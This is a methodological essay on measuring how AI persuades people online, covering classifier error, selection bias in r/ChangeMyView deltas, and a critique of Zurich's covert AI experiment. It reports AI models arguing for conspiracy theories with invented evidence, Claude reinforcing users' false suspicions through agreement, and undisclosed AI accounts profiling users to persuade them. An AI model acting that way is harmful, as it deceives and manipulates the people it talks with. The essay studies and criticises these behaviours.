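Mistakes in the second step can make many users appear to have switched sides when they haven't. Suppose a researcher classifies each of 1,000 users as for or against a policy, once before the event and once after. Suppose also that 5% of them truly switch sides, and that each classification has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A user who didn't switch will appear to have done so if exactly one classification is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A user who did switch will appear to have done so if both classifications are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.

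| | Appear to switch | Appear not to switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly switched | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Did not switch | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

About 21% of the users (212) appear to switch, which is four times the true share. Only 41 of them, or about one in five, really did. Most people keep their opinions most of the time, so there are far more chances to misread someone who didn't switch than to detect someone who did. Even if each reading were wrong only 2% of the time, nearly half of the apparent switches would be false.

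In principle a researcher can correct for this. If e is the error rate of each reading and q = 2e(1 − e) is the chance that exactly one of the two is wrong, then:

true share = (apparent share − q) ÷ (1 − 2q)

With an apparent share of 21.2% and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives back 5%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the error rate, which researchers know only roughly. Assuming an error rate of 8% would raise the estimated share of users who switched to 9%, while assuming 12% would lower it to almost zero.

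A comparison group helps more. If nobody in that group truly switched, 18% of its members would still appear to, compared with 21.2% of the people who met the AI account. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is smaller than the true effect of 5 points, but it doesn't consist mostly of false switches. Averaging several posts per person also helps, as long as the errors are random. Neither remedy works if meeting the AI account changes how often the classifier is wrong. After arguing with an AI, people might write more cautiously or borrow its phrases to mock them, and the classifier could misread their posts more often than the comparison group's.

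### The gap between posts and opinions

All of this assumes that a post, read correctly, reveals what its author thinks. Joseph and colleagues compared tweets with survey answers, and their results make that assumption doubtful.

Two of the researchers read each of 1,372 tweets and recorded how confident they were, and a third settled disagreements. The two readers agreed on almost every tweet when both felt very confident. But neither felt very confident about 61% of the tweets about lockdowns, and their agreement on those was poor. Many parents, for instance, complained that teaching their children at home was exhausting. Such a complaint is weak evidence of a parent's view on lockdown policy, and many of the same parents supported lockdowns as a public health measure.

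In the survey, 44% of respondents gave answers on vaccines that the researchers counted as neutral, as did 37% on lockdowns, but the readers of the tweets almost never confidently identified anyone as neutral. This matters for studies of persuasion because people who change sides presumably spend some time in the middle. A method that can't identify neutral people will miss a change from opposed to unsure, or will record it late and all at once, when the person next tweets with conviction. Joseph and colleagues think tweets may be better suited to studying collective shifts among people who have already made up their minds.

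Where tweets and surveys disagreed, the tweets also consistently looked more liberal. Excluding neutral answers, about a quarter of the people whose tweets seemed to oppose Donald Trump had backed him in a survey. Joseph and colleagues note that Twitter's users leaned left at the time, which may have affected what people were willing to say there. If someone's tweets differ from their opinions by the same amount before and after an event, subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the difference. But if the event changes what the person feels comfortable saying in public, the subtraction will count that as a change of opinion.

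Language models have since made ratings of posts more consistent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), five models from different companies rated how far each of a set of posts supported a conspiracy theory. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the same measure, agreement on Joseph and colleagues' lockdown tweets was 0.40 when neither reader was very confident.

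One of the researchers also rated 150 of the posts by hand, and agreed with the models 87% of the time on whether a post was for or against the theory. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the researcher's, which suggests that the models make some of the same mistakes. The 13% disagreement rate is close to the 10% error rate in the example above, though the researchers chose the 150 posts to be a hard test. The models also had the exact claim at issue and the author's own earlier description of it, which a forum researcher may lack. Even a model that reads text perfectly can't recover an opinion that the author left out.

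### When belief and posts come apart

The conspiracy study shows how large that last problem can be, because the researchers measured beliefs and posts in the same people. In its fourth experiment, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, wrote a social media post about it as they naturally would, and said how likely they would be to share the post. Then they talked with one of four AI models. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and wrote a second post.

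Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) moved belief by about the same amount in both directions, raising it by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory and lowering it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against it. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against a theory even when instructed to promote it.

Conversations against the theory changed what participants said they would post far more than conversations for it did. After conversations against the theory, the percentage of participants who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would probably share a post opposing it rose by 22. After conversations for the theory, the percentage who would probably share a supporting post rose by about 9 points each with Claude and Grok and by 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

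The belief ratings indicate that these AI models are good at both spreading and debunking conspiracy theories, whereas the posts alone would suggest that they are good at debunking them and poor at spreading them. Changes in belief and changes in posts were only loosely correlated, at 0.41 among people who heard arguments for the theory and 0.34 among those who heard arguments against it. The gap in posting between the two kinds of conversation was just as large among participants whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side, so some of them must have changed what they were willing to post without coming to agree with the AI.

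Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that could turn out to be false, because this can damage their reputation. If so, someone whom an AI had half convinced of a conspiracy theory would not post about it, and someone who had just heard strong counterarguments would stop posting about it even if they still half believed it.

The posts could be the better measure if participants moved the slider to please the researchers but wouldn't put their names to a belief they didn't hold. Costello and colleagues reply that a wish to please should have affected the ratings and the posts equally. I don't think that settles it, because even an imaginary post feels riskier than moving a slider. But the objection doesn't easily explain why, in the conversations against the theory, people changed their posts even when they hadn't moved the slider.

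The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories. What people say they would share is only a proxy for what they do share. If anything, a real audience should make people more cautious.

When researchers infer beliefs from posts, the likely direction of error depends on which views are respectable. Measurements based on public posts and deletions will tend to underestimate how often an AI talks people into views that would embarrass them, and overestimate how often it talks them out of such views. The deletions on X fit this pattern, since a public note makes a post more embarrassing whether or not its author accepts the note. In a community where the conspiracy theory is the respectable view, the bias could well be reversed.

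### What people tell a chatbot

Conversations with a chatbot have no audience, so people have less reason to guard their reputation. The transcript also includes exactly what the AI wrote before the person responded. Users sometimes say they have adopted a view, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for such statements in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

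The study examined how often AI conversations leave people with false beliefs or with moral judgments that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. It did not cover persuasion in general. To protect users' privacy, it used AI models to read the conversations. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each of the three harms, from none to severe. When it rated any of them as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. For false beliefs, these signs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions the user had taken because of the belief.

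The classifiers found such signs of false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had come to believe in things like coordinated police surveillance or vast financial frauds. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound, since many people who adopt a false belief never tell the chatbot. They could only examine each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who said in a later conversation that they had acted on the AI's advice. The first filter also dropped about 10% of the relevant conversations in tests.

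As with deltas, though, this argument applies only to missed cases. "This makes so much sense" can be a courtesy, and people also write fiction with chatbots or test them with claims they don't believe. The classifiers flagged only about one conversation in 2,000, so mistakenly flagging one in 4,000 would account for half of the flags. In validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can determine whether the model checked for an adopted belief at all.

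The logs also provide little evidence about causes. Claude most often distorted people's view of reality by agreeing with what they already suspected, and users typically asked for this agreement and built on it. Someone who begins a conversation suspecting they are being followed and ends it certain has changed their belief, but they might have become certain without Claude.

Because the classifiers were designed to detect harm, they missed ordinary persuasion. If Claude convinced someone that the trails behind aircraft are only condensation, and the person said so, the classifiers would not count the conversation. Researchers could write a classifier for any stated change of view, true or false, and Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts for others to adapt. But researchers would still need a way to tell a changed belief from a polite reply, and users' ratings won't provide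 one. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

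## Selection and confounding in platform signals

Researchers can count a changed mind on r/ChangeMyView only if someone joins the forum, posts a view, reads a reply, acknowledges that it changed their view, and leaves the post online. Cases drop out at each step, and the remaining cases differ from the ones lost.

### Who joins and who posts

The forum attracts unusually heavy users of Reddit. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that its members took part in 107 forums on average, compared with 46 for users of r/AskReddit, and wrote more than four times as many comments in political and social forums. The two groups had similar interests, spreading those comments across the forums in much the same pattern (a correlation of 0.97). Freeborn and colleagues add that members are self-selected for good-faith debate and fluent English, and that the forum has relatively few posts on polarising political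 topics or on issues outside the West. An AI system that does well there might do worse on the divisive topics that worry evaluators most.

It is hard to say how much less persuasive the same arguments would be to people outside the forum. Members are probably more open-minded than most people, but *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) cautions that non-members are not necessarily closed-minded.

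Fewer people post a view than argue with one. Manzoor (2020), in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, counted 143,891 challengers and 60,573 original posters between March 2013 and October 2019, so more than half of the challengers never posted a view. People are also more likely to post a view they have begun to doubt, so those who post are easier to persuade than others who hold the same view.

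### Unread replies and silent changes

An OP may not read every reply. The political and social posts that Monti, Aiello and colleagues studied in *The language of opinion change on social media* drew an average of about 80 comments each.

When comparing the wording of replies, Tan and colleagues guarded against this problem by using only threads in which at least three unsuccessful challengers had replied before the OP's last comment. This makes it more likely that the OP saw some of the failed arguments, though an OP who is still commenting has not necessarily read every earlier reply.

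An OP who is persuaded by a reply may never say so. A missing delta therefore doesn't show that the OP's view stayed the same. Researchers often have to treat it as if it did, because the data don't distinguish an OP who was unpersuaded from one who never read the reply or who was persuaded but didn't say so.

### Posts that disappear

Users delete posts and moderators remove them, and researchers usually exclude posts whose text is missing. Tan and colleagues left out threads whose original poster had deleted their Reddit account before the researchers collected the data. The dataset in *Change My Frame* omits deleted and removed posts and keeps only replies that won a delta. Keeping only those replies suits a study of how people reframe one another's views, but the dataset can't be used to calculate a success rate because it has no unsuccessful replies.

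These losses are unlikely to be random. Moderators can remove a post if its author doesn't seem open to persuasion, and such a post is also unlikely to end in a delta. Moderation therefore probably makes the delta rate higher among surviving posts than among all posts. Deletion by authors could have the opposite effect if people take down views they no longer hold. A study that discards deleted posts, as the Zurich team did, could therefore overstate or understate the delta rate.

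Researchers can sometimes recover records of deleted posts. Chuai and colleagues' main analysis of corrected accounts on X covered only posts that were still accessible, but they also found records of 404 deleted posts on the Community Notes Leaderboard. They could use only 108 of these, because the other accounts had received another correction in the preceding 28 days. They found no significant difference in later posting between the deleted and surviving cases, but with so few deleted posts, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

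### A model of the recorded rate

A simple model shows how these losses combine. Let R be the delta rate per direct reply, meaning the share of replies that earn a delta from the OP. Then:

R = v[pa + (1 − p)f]

Here v is the chance that the OP reads the reply, and p is the chance that reading it changes the OP's mind. If it does, a is the chance that the OP acknowledges the change with a delta. If it doesn't, f is the chance that the OP awards a delta anyway. The earlier formula for the delta rate did not separate unread replies from unpersuasive ones, but f now applies only to replies that the OP has read.

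Suppose that challenger A replies quickly and on easy-going topics, while challenger B arrives late and argues about views that people find embarrassing to give up:

| | Read (v) | Changes a reader's mind (p) | Acknowledged (a) | Awarded without a change (f) | Delta rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 7.0% |
| Challenger B | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 3.4% |

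A's delta rate is 0.9 × (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.070, and B's is 0.5 × (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.01) = 0.034. B's rate is about half of A's, even though B persuades 15% of the OPs who read its replies and A persuades only 10%.

B's advantage disappears for two reasons. First, the OPs it persuades are less willing to say so, which leaves each challenger with sincere deltas from 6% of its readers. Second, far fewer OPs read B's replies.

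One could argue that unread replies should count as failures, since they persuade nobody. Per reply posted, A changes 9% of minds (0.9 × 0.10) and B changes 7.5%, so A is ahead by that standard, although by much less than the delta rates suggest. A measure of what A and B achieved on this forum should include unread replies, but an estimate of what B could do in a private conversation, where the other person reads everything, should leave them out.

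Under this model, very different rates of persuasion can produce the same delta rate. A delta rate of 3.5% could mean that every OP reads every reply, nobody changes their mind, and OPs award deltas for politeness 3.5% of the time. It could also mean that half of OPs read the reply, 17.5% of those change their minds, 40% of those persuaded award a delta, and nobody awards one without being persuaded.

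Comparisons between challengers are safer if v, a and f are the same for both. The difference between their delta rates is then v(a − f) times the difference in p, so the better persuader has the higher rate as long as OPs are more likely to award a delta after a real change than without one. With A's values, v(a − f) is about 0.52, so the delta rates would show roughly half of the true difference.

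But v, a and f depend partly on the reply itself. A very long reply might lower v, and a flattering one might raise f. These values might therefore still differ between AI and human replies even if a researcher randomly assigned the replies to posts.

### What to count

Published delta rates for the same forum run from 1% to 47%, mostly because researchers divide by different things.

| Study | What the rate counts | Share with a delta |
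|---|---|---|
| Petruzzellis and colleagues | Posts on political and social topics that still had text | 47% |
| Monti and colleagues | Posts on political and social topics that still had text | 44% |
| Tan and colleagues | Posts with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the OP | about 30% |
| Manzoor | Posts | 23.5% |
| Manzoor | Debates, each started by one challenger's direct reply to a post | 3.5% |
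| Monti and colleagues | All comments on political and social posts | 1% |

Manzoor's two rates describe the same threads. Each post attracted about 11 challengers, so a success rate of 3.5% per challenger gives an average of 0.39 deltas per post. Posts that received any deltas averaged 1.7, so 23.5% of posts received at least one.

The 47% rate in Petruzzellis and colleagues' study comes from 18,843 posts with a delta and 21,005 without. They started with about 65,000 posts that still had text and used a classifier to select the political and social ones. If posts without a delta lose their text more often, leaving out posts with no text raises the rate. But this probably can't explain the whole gap between 47% and Manzoor's 23.5%. Even if none of the excluded posts had a delta, they would have to make up half of all posts to double the rate. The choice of topics, or the way each team matched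 deltas to posts, may account for some of the rest.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives another typical success rate, 10–15% of counterarguments. Counting only posts that ended in a delta could produce such a number. Manzoor's 36,187 successful debates took place under 21,576 posts, and if those posts drew the usual 11 challengers each, about 15% of their debates succeeded.

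An AI account that replied once to each post and won a delta 3.5% of the time would therefore be as successful as Manzoor's average challenger. But it would look more than three times as persuasive as people when compared with the rate for all comments, and less than a quarter as persuasive when compared with the 15%.

### Confounding within a thread

Even with the right unit, two challengers' delta rates can differ for reasons unrelated to their arguments, such as timing. Early challengers do better, and Manzoor estimated that arriving about 24 places further back in the queue lowers the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, a quarter of the average rate. Software that replies within minutes at any hour would gain from this whatever it wrote. But the advantage is modest. When Tan and colleagues paired similar replies to the same post, arrival order alone predicted which one succeeded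 only 54.3% of the time.

Length is a better guide, as the longer of two opening replies won the delta about 60% of the time. Counting everything the challenger wrote in the exchange raised this to 66%, but part of the rise may be reverse causation, because an OP who is being persuaded keeps answering and the challenger then writes more. Length may also reflect how much the challenger knows or cares about the topic. A language model can write 400 words as easily as 40, so an adjustment for length based on human replies might not suit AI ones.

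To test whether length explained their other results, Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Vocabulary overlap between reply and post still predicted the winner almost as well as before.

Challengers also choose which posts to answer, and someone who picks easy topics will collect more deltas. Monti and colleagues argue that this is a minor problem because OPs don't control who replies to them, but challengers could still seek out OPs who seem ready to change their minds. The best evidence for Monti and colleagues' view comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that neither people nor software could reliably spot a persuadable OP from the post alone. However, a challenger who arrives later can also read the OP's replies to earlier challengers.

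Monti and colleagues also found that a comment's odds of a delta were about 71% lower when its writer and the OP took part in exactly the same political forums. Presumably many of these writers agreed with the OP and were not trying to change the OP's mind. Adjusting for politics barely altered the study's main results on which kinds of language are associated with deltas. But even its fullest statistical model explained very little of the variation in which comments earned deltas, so unmeasured factors could still have a large influence.

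When several challengers reply to the same post, a delta can overstate how much difference its recipient made. About a third of Manzoor's debates involved more than two people. Suppose an AI account makes a point that a human challenger would have made an hour later, and the OP would have given that person the delta. The AI's delta rate goes up and the human's goes down, but no additional person has changed their mind. If AI accounts replied to most posts, they could even lower the human rate that researchers use as a benchmark.

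### News from outside

Outside events can change people's opinions during an argument. Freeborn and colleagues describe the Senate hearing of September 2018 at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified about her accusation of sexual assault. The share of Americans polled who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42% before the hearing to 22% a few days later.

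If some people argued with an AI account the week of the hearing, a comparison group would remove the hearing's effect only if it reacted to the hearing in the same way they did. After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. If the people who met the AI were mostly Democrats and the comparison group was mostly Republican, subtracting one group's change from the other's would make the estimate of the AI's effect less accurate.

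### Reputation and the order of arrival

The forum shows each challenger's total of past deltas next to their name, and an OP may defer to someone with a high total. Comparing challengers with high and low totals can't isolate this deference, because people who have won many deltas probably also argue better. Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Influence via Ethos*, tried to separate reputation from skill with an instrumental variable, which shifts the supposed cause (reputation) and affects the outcome (winning a delta) only through that cause.

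Their instrument came from the competition that a challenger had faced in earlier debates. In Manzoor's 2020 presentation of the work, it is the challenger's average place in the queue in past threads. Imagine two equally skilled people, one of whom happened to arrive early in past threads while the other arrived late. The early one will have won more deltas and so has a better reputation today. If both now join similar threads at the same place in the queue and the early one still wins more often, reputation is the likely reason. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

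effect of one reputation point = (difference in success rate linked to past place) ÷ (difference in reputation linked to past place)

For example, if challengers with a history of early arrival had 20 more points than the others and won 5.3% of their debates, compared with 3.5% for the others, each point would raise the win rate by 1.8 ÷ 20, or 0.09 percentage points.

The analysis covered more than a million debates. It compared challengers under the same post, which removes differences in topic and in how open the original poster was. It also adjusted for each challenger's past success rate, their place in the current queue and the text of their reply. To adjust for the text, the researchers used double machine learning, in which neural networks predicted a challenger's success, reputation and past place in the queue from the words of the reply and the post it answered. The researchers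 subtracted these predictions and ran the instrumental-variable analysis on what remained.

Manzoor and colleagues found that ten more reputation points raise a challenger's chance of success by 31% relative to the forum's average success rate. In the 2020 version of the paper, they estimated the increase at 26%, or 0.9 percentage points on an average of 3.5%. Ten points is a large increase for most challengers, since the median challenger in a debate had one point.

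The result depends mainly on the assumption that, after these adjustments, past place in the queue affects today's success only through reputation. This could fail if habitual latecomers argue differently, for instance because they write slowly and carefully. The researchers argue that such differences would show in the text, which they adjusted for. But the 2020 version represented replies using a vocabulary of 4,926 words, which can miss much of what makes an argument convincing. Early arrival might also give people more practice with attentive OPs, though Manzoor found no detectable tendency for members to win more often as they gained experience.

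Adjusting for skill by holding people's past success rates constant can bring back some of the difference in skill that the instrument is supposed to avoid, because those rates depend partly on people's past places in the queue. Of two people with the same success rate, the one who usually arrived late probably argues better, having done equally well from a worse position.

Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) avoided these assumptions in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online* by running a randomised experiment that hid some challengers' delta totals. The experiment confirmed that OPs respond to these totals. As an AI account goes from no deltas to dozens, its delta rate could therefore change even if the quality of its arguments stays the same.

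Instruments for AI persuasion itself are harder to find. An outage at an AI company might serve as one, because accounts that rely on its model can't reply to posts during the outage. But human challengers who use the same model to draft their replies would also lose access to it, so the outage would affect deltas through human replies too.

### How far adjustment can repair the damage

When researchers have no instrumental variable, they usually measure whatever confounders they can and compare cases that are alike on them. To find out whether this works, they can try it on a platform that has also run a randomised experiment and see whether the two estimates agree.

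Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used an experiment to study peer influence on link sharing on Facebook. When someone shares an article after a friend did, the friend may have influenced them. But friends tend to have similar interests and read the same websites, so the second person might have found and shared the article anyway. To separate these explanations, Facebook randomly withheld some stories about a friend's link from people's feeds. People shared a link 0.130% of the time if they saw that a friend had shared it, and 0.019% of the time if Facebook withheld the story. Seeing the friend's post therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

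The researchers then replaced the experimental control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link. This comparison made sharing appear 28.5 times as likely, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender reduced the overestimate to 231%, and adding facts about how people used Facebook, such as their number of friends and how often they visited, reduced it only to 195%. Adjusting instead for age, gender and how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months reduced it to 31%. With all 3,719 variables, including past sharing from thousands of other websites, the estimate was 7.4 times, statistically indistinguishable from the experimental estimate.

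Advertising studies on the same platform are far less encouraging. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. They set aside each experiment's control group and compared people who saw the ad with people who were eligible to see it but did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. They tried both propensity score matching and double machine learning, the method Manzoor and colleagues used. The table shows the median increase they attributed to the ads with each method.

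| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors in individual campaigns could be larger than these medians suggest. In the version Gordon and colleagues published in 2023, the estimate for final steps typically missed the experimental result by 62 percentage points, while the median true increase was 6%. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) reports similar errors for 15 US experiments. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three regardless of method.

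Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook decides who sees an ad through an auction that depends partly on its prediction of how likely each person is to respond. It constantly updates these predictions and doesn't normally keep the details of each auction, so researchers can't reconstruct why one person saw the ad and another didn't. Adjustment worked better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser already. Original posters on r/ChangeMyView resemble the second audience because they have come to the forum to have their views challenged.

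The two sets of results look more alike when their errors are expressed as percentages. Eckles and Bakshy's best estimate of the ratio was 7.4 instead of 6.8, about 10% too high. In the advertising results, the median double machine learning estimate for final steps such as purchases was 1.24 instead of 1.05, about 18% too high. Errors of this size matter little when the true ratio is 6.8, but they are much larger than an effect of 5%. Differences between two competent persuaders are probably much closer in size to the advertising effects. Even the effect of ten reputation points, a ratio of 1.31, is smaller than the 42% error that remained for page views after adjusting for thousands of variables (1.83 instead of 1.29).

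Researchers who study deltas also lack records of the same person doing the same thing before, which Eckles and Bakshy used to correct their estimate. In Petruzzellis and colleagues' data, 84% of the people who had awarded a delta had awarded only one. Researchers could use people's activity elsewhere on Reddit instead, but adjusting for general facts about how people used Facebook left Eckles and Bakshy's estimate almost three times too high.

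## The University of Zurich's covert AI experiment on Reddit

Random assignment avoids many of these problems, and the Zurich team used it on r/ChangeMyView, but only to decide which kind of AI reply a post received. The team's main claim, reported in *Can AI Change Your View?*, is that its AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human replies did, and that comparison was not randomised.

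That document is an unsigned extended abstract. The original stopped being publicly available in April 2025, amid an outcry over the secret use of AI, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy. The researchers decided not to publish a full paper, so outsiders have had to judge the results from the abstract, the study plan and the comments themselves.

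### How the system wrote its replies

A model first checked whether a challenger could answer each posted view without knowing about anything after December 2023, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the models that wrote the replies. If not, the system skipped the post. The team then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply, balancing the groups by topic and readability.

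Generic replies drew only on the post's title and text. For personalised replies, another model read the OP's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The team told this model to look for clues such as regional slang and local sports teams, and allowed it to answer "unknown"; 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

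The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a model picked the best through a knockout tournament. The winning draft was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, typically close to 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content. According to the team, no forum member suggested that AI had written the comments.

### The reported results

The team's rates cover the 478 posts that remained after it discarded deleted ones.

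| Kind of reply | Delta rate per reply | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

The human baseline covers only direct replies to a post. The team counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. This can inflate the human success rate, since the delta may have gone to someone else's later comment. The resulting rate of 2.7% is not far from the 3.5% per debate that Manzoor found in older data.

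To calculate the percentiles, the team worked out the delta rate of each person who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts were those who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began. Personalised replies had a higher delta rate than 99.4% of regular users and 98.2% of experts.

The team described this result as "critically approaching" thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, citing a framework that rates AI systems against skilled people. Single comments to people who had asked for counterarguments are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. A chatbot that Velez and colleagues later tested in everyday use barely changed opinions.

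### What the random assignment can show

Random assignment supports only the study's comparison between kinds of AI reply. Personalised replies beat generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that personal information helped, though it doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit.

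Community-aligned replies did about half as well as generic ones. The interval for this difference runs from just above zero to about 15 points, so it is probably not due to chance, though it could be. The cause is also unclear. The generic and personalised drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the community-aligned drafts all came from the retrained GPT-4o. Imitating successful commenters may have made the replies worse, or the tournament may have selected from less varied drafts.

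These results don't show how AI compares with people at persuasion. The team did not randomly assign some posts a human reply instead of an AI one, so the baseline comes from comments people wrote on posts they chose to answer. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the baseline excludes posts about recent events, as the AI sample does.

The experiment also had no control group of posts randomly assigned to get no AI replies. A control group would have shown whether the AI replies produced additional deltas or received ones that would otherwise have gone to human commenters.

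### The discarded posts

The team discarded 583 of its 1,061 posts, or 55%. Munger, a social scientist who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, calls this "classic post-treatment bias" in *do not worry about ethical implications*. He argues that the AI probably did better on the remaining posts, which "could explain the entirety of the effect".

We can test that claim with the published figures. Suppose that none of the discarded posts gave the AI a delta, and that each kind of reply lost the same share of its posts. Then the delta rate across all 1,061 posts is 0.45 (478 ÷ 1,061) times the published rate.

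| Kind of reply | Published rate | Worst-case rate | Approximate 95% interval | Worst case ÷ human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Generic AI | 0.168 | 0.076 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 1.5 |

All three rates are still above 0.027, although the interval for community-aligned replies now includes it. Discarded posts therefore can't explain all of the gap between the AI replies and the published baseline, but they could explain more than half of it, which is reason enough not to quote "three to six times" as a finding.

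The team did not report how many posts each group lost, and uneven losses would change these figures. But the published rates and intervals are possible only if each group kept between 150 and 167 posts. If the team assigned about the same number of posts to each group, then each also lost about the same number. The comparison could still be unfair, because one kind of reply might have driven away stubborn original posters while another drove away persuadable ones.

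The percentile claims are much more fragile. Community-aligned replies, at a rate of 0.090, ranked above 75.4% of experts, so about a quarter of experts had rates at least that high. In the worst case, personalised and generic replies would fall below 0.090, and at least that share of experts would have higher rates.

The worst case seems plausible. The AI usually replied long before the forum's three-hour deadline for OPs to start answering, so many of the discarded posts may have had absent authors who would not have given anyone a delta.

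But in that case human replies to the same posts also failed, so the comparison depends on whether the human baseline includes them. If the baseline excludes deleted posts, adding them back would lower both success rates. If 55% of human replies were also under deleted posts, the human rate would fall from 0.027 to 0.012, and generic replies would again be about six times as successful. If the baseline already includes deleted posts, the worst-case table is the fairer comparison. The abstract does not state whether the baseline includes deleted posts, or whether "deleted" covers posts that moderators removed.

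The study plan, which Munger quotes, also called for researchers to delete any comment that was ethically problematic or revealed that it was written by AI, and to discard the post. A comment that revealed this had presumably failed to persuade, so the rule removes failures from the data. The team did not report how often posts were discarded this way or whether the 1,061 posts include them.

Munger considers only deletions that favour the AI. But if some original posters deleted their posts because a reply had changed their minds, the published rates could be too low.

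### The other deltas

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a Reddit comment in which the researchers said their accounts had received 137 deltas. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments, which would make the rate 7.7%, less than half the published rates for generic and personalised replies.

The two sets of figures measure different things. The published rates imply about 70 deltas across the 478 analysed posts, so the accounts must have earned the other 67 or so outside those posts.

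The accounts evidently wrote their 1,783 comments on several hundred more posts than the 1,061 that the abstract counts. Jaidka and Ahmed counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads in the set that moderators later released with Reddit's permission, so the accounts rarely commented twice in the same thread, unless the release omits follow-up replies. Some of the extra posts may date from after the team wrote the abstract, since it describes the experiment as still running. Others may have been outside r/ChangeMyView, as the released comments come from five forums.

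*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that, according to the researchers, Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still post, but other users can't see its comments, so comments posted during a ban couldn't earn a delta. If the 1,783 comments include hidden ones, 7.7% understates how well the visible comments did. The abstract doesn't mention these accounts, so it is unclear whether their posts are among the 1,061, the 478 or neither.

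If all 67 extra deltas came from the discarded posts, the accounts won 137 deltas on 1,061 posts, a rate of 12.9%. In the worst case, where none did, they won 70, a rate of 6.6%. The true overall rate for those posts should lie between the two, and both are above the published human baseline.

### Effort and the human baseline

Even if the gap between AI and human comments were recorded perfectly, it might reflect effort rather than skill. Munger points out that few forum members will write as much as a language model can. The median AI comment in the release had 226 words and was chosen from 16 drafts, while a human reply in the baseline might be a single, quickly written sentence.

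The abstract treats every direct reply as an attempt to change the OP's view, although the rules also allow clarifying questions. A question such as "What do you mean by high-demand subjects?" therefore counts as a failed persuasion attempt in the human baseline, even though the commenter may not have been trying to persuade anyone yet.

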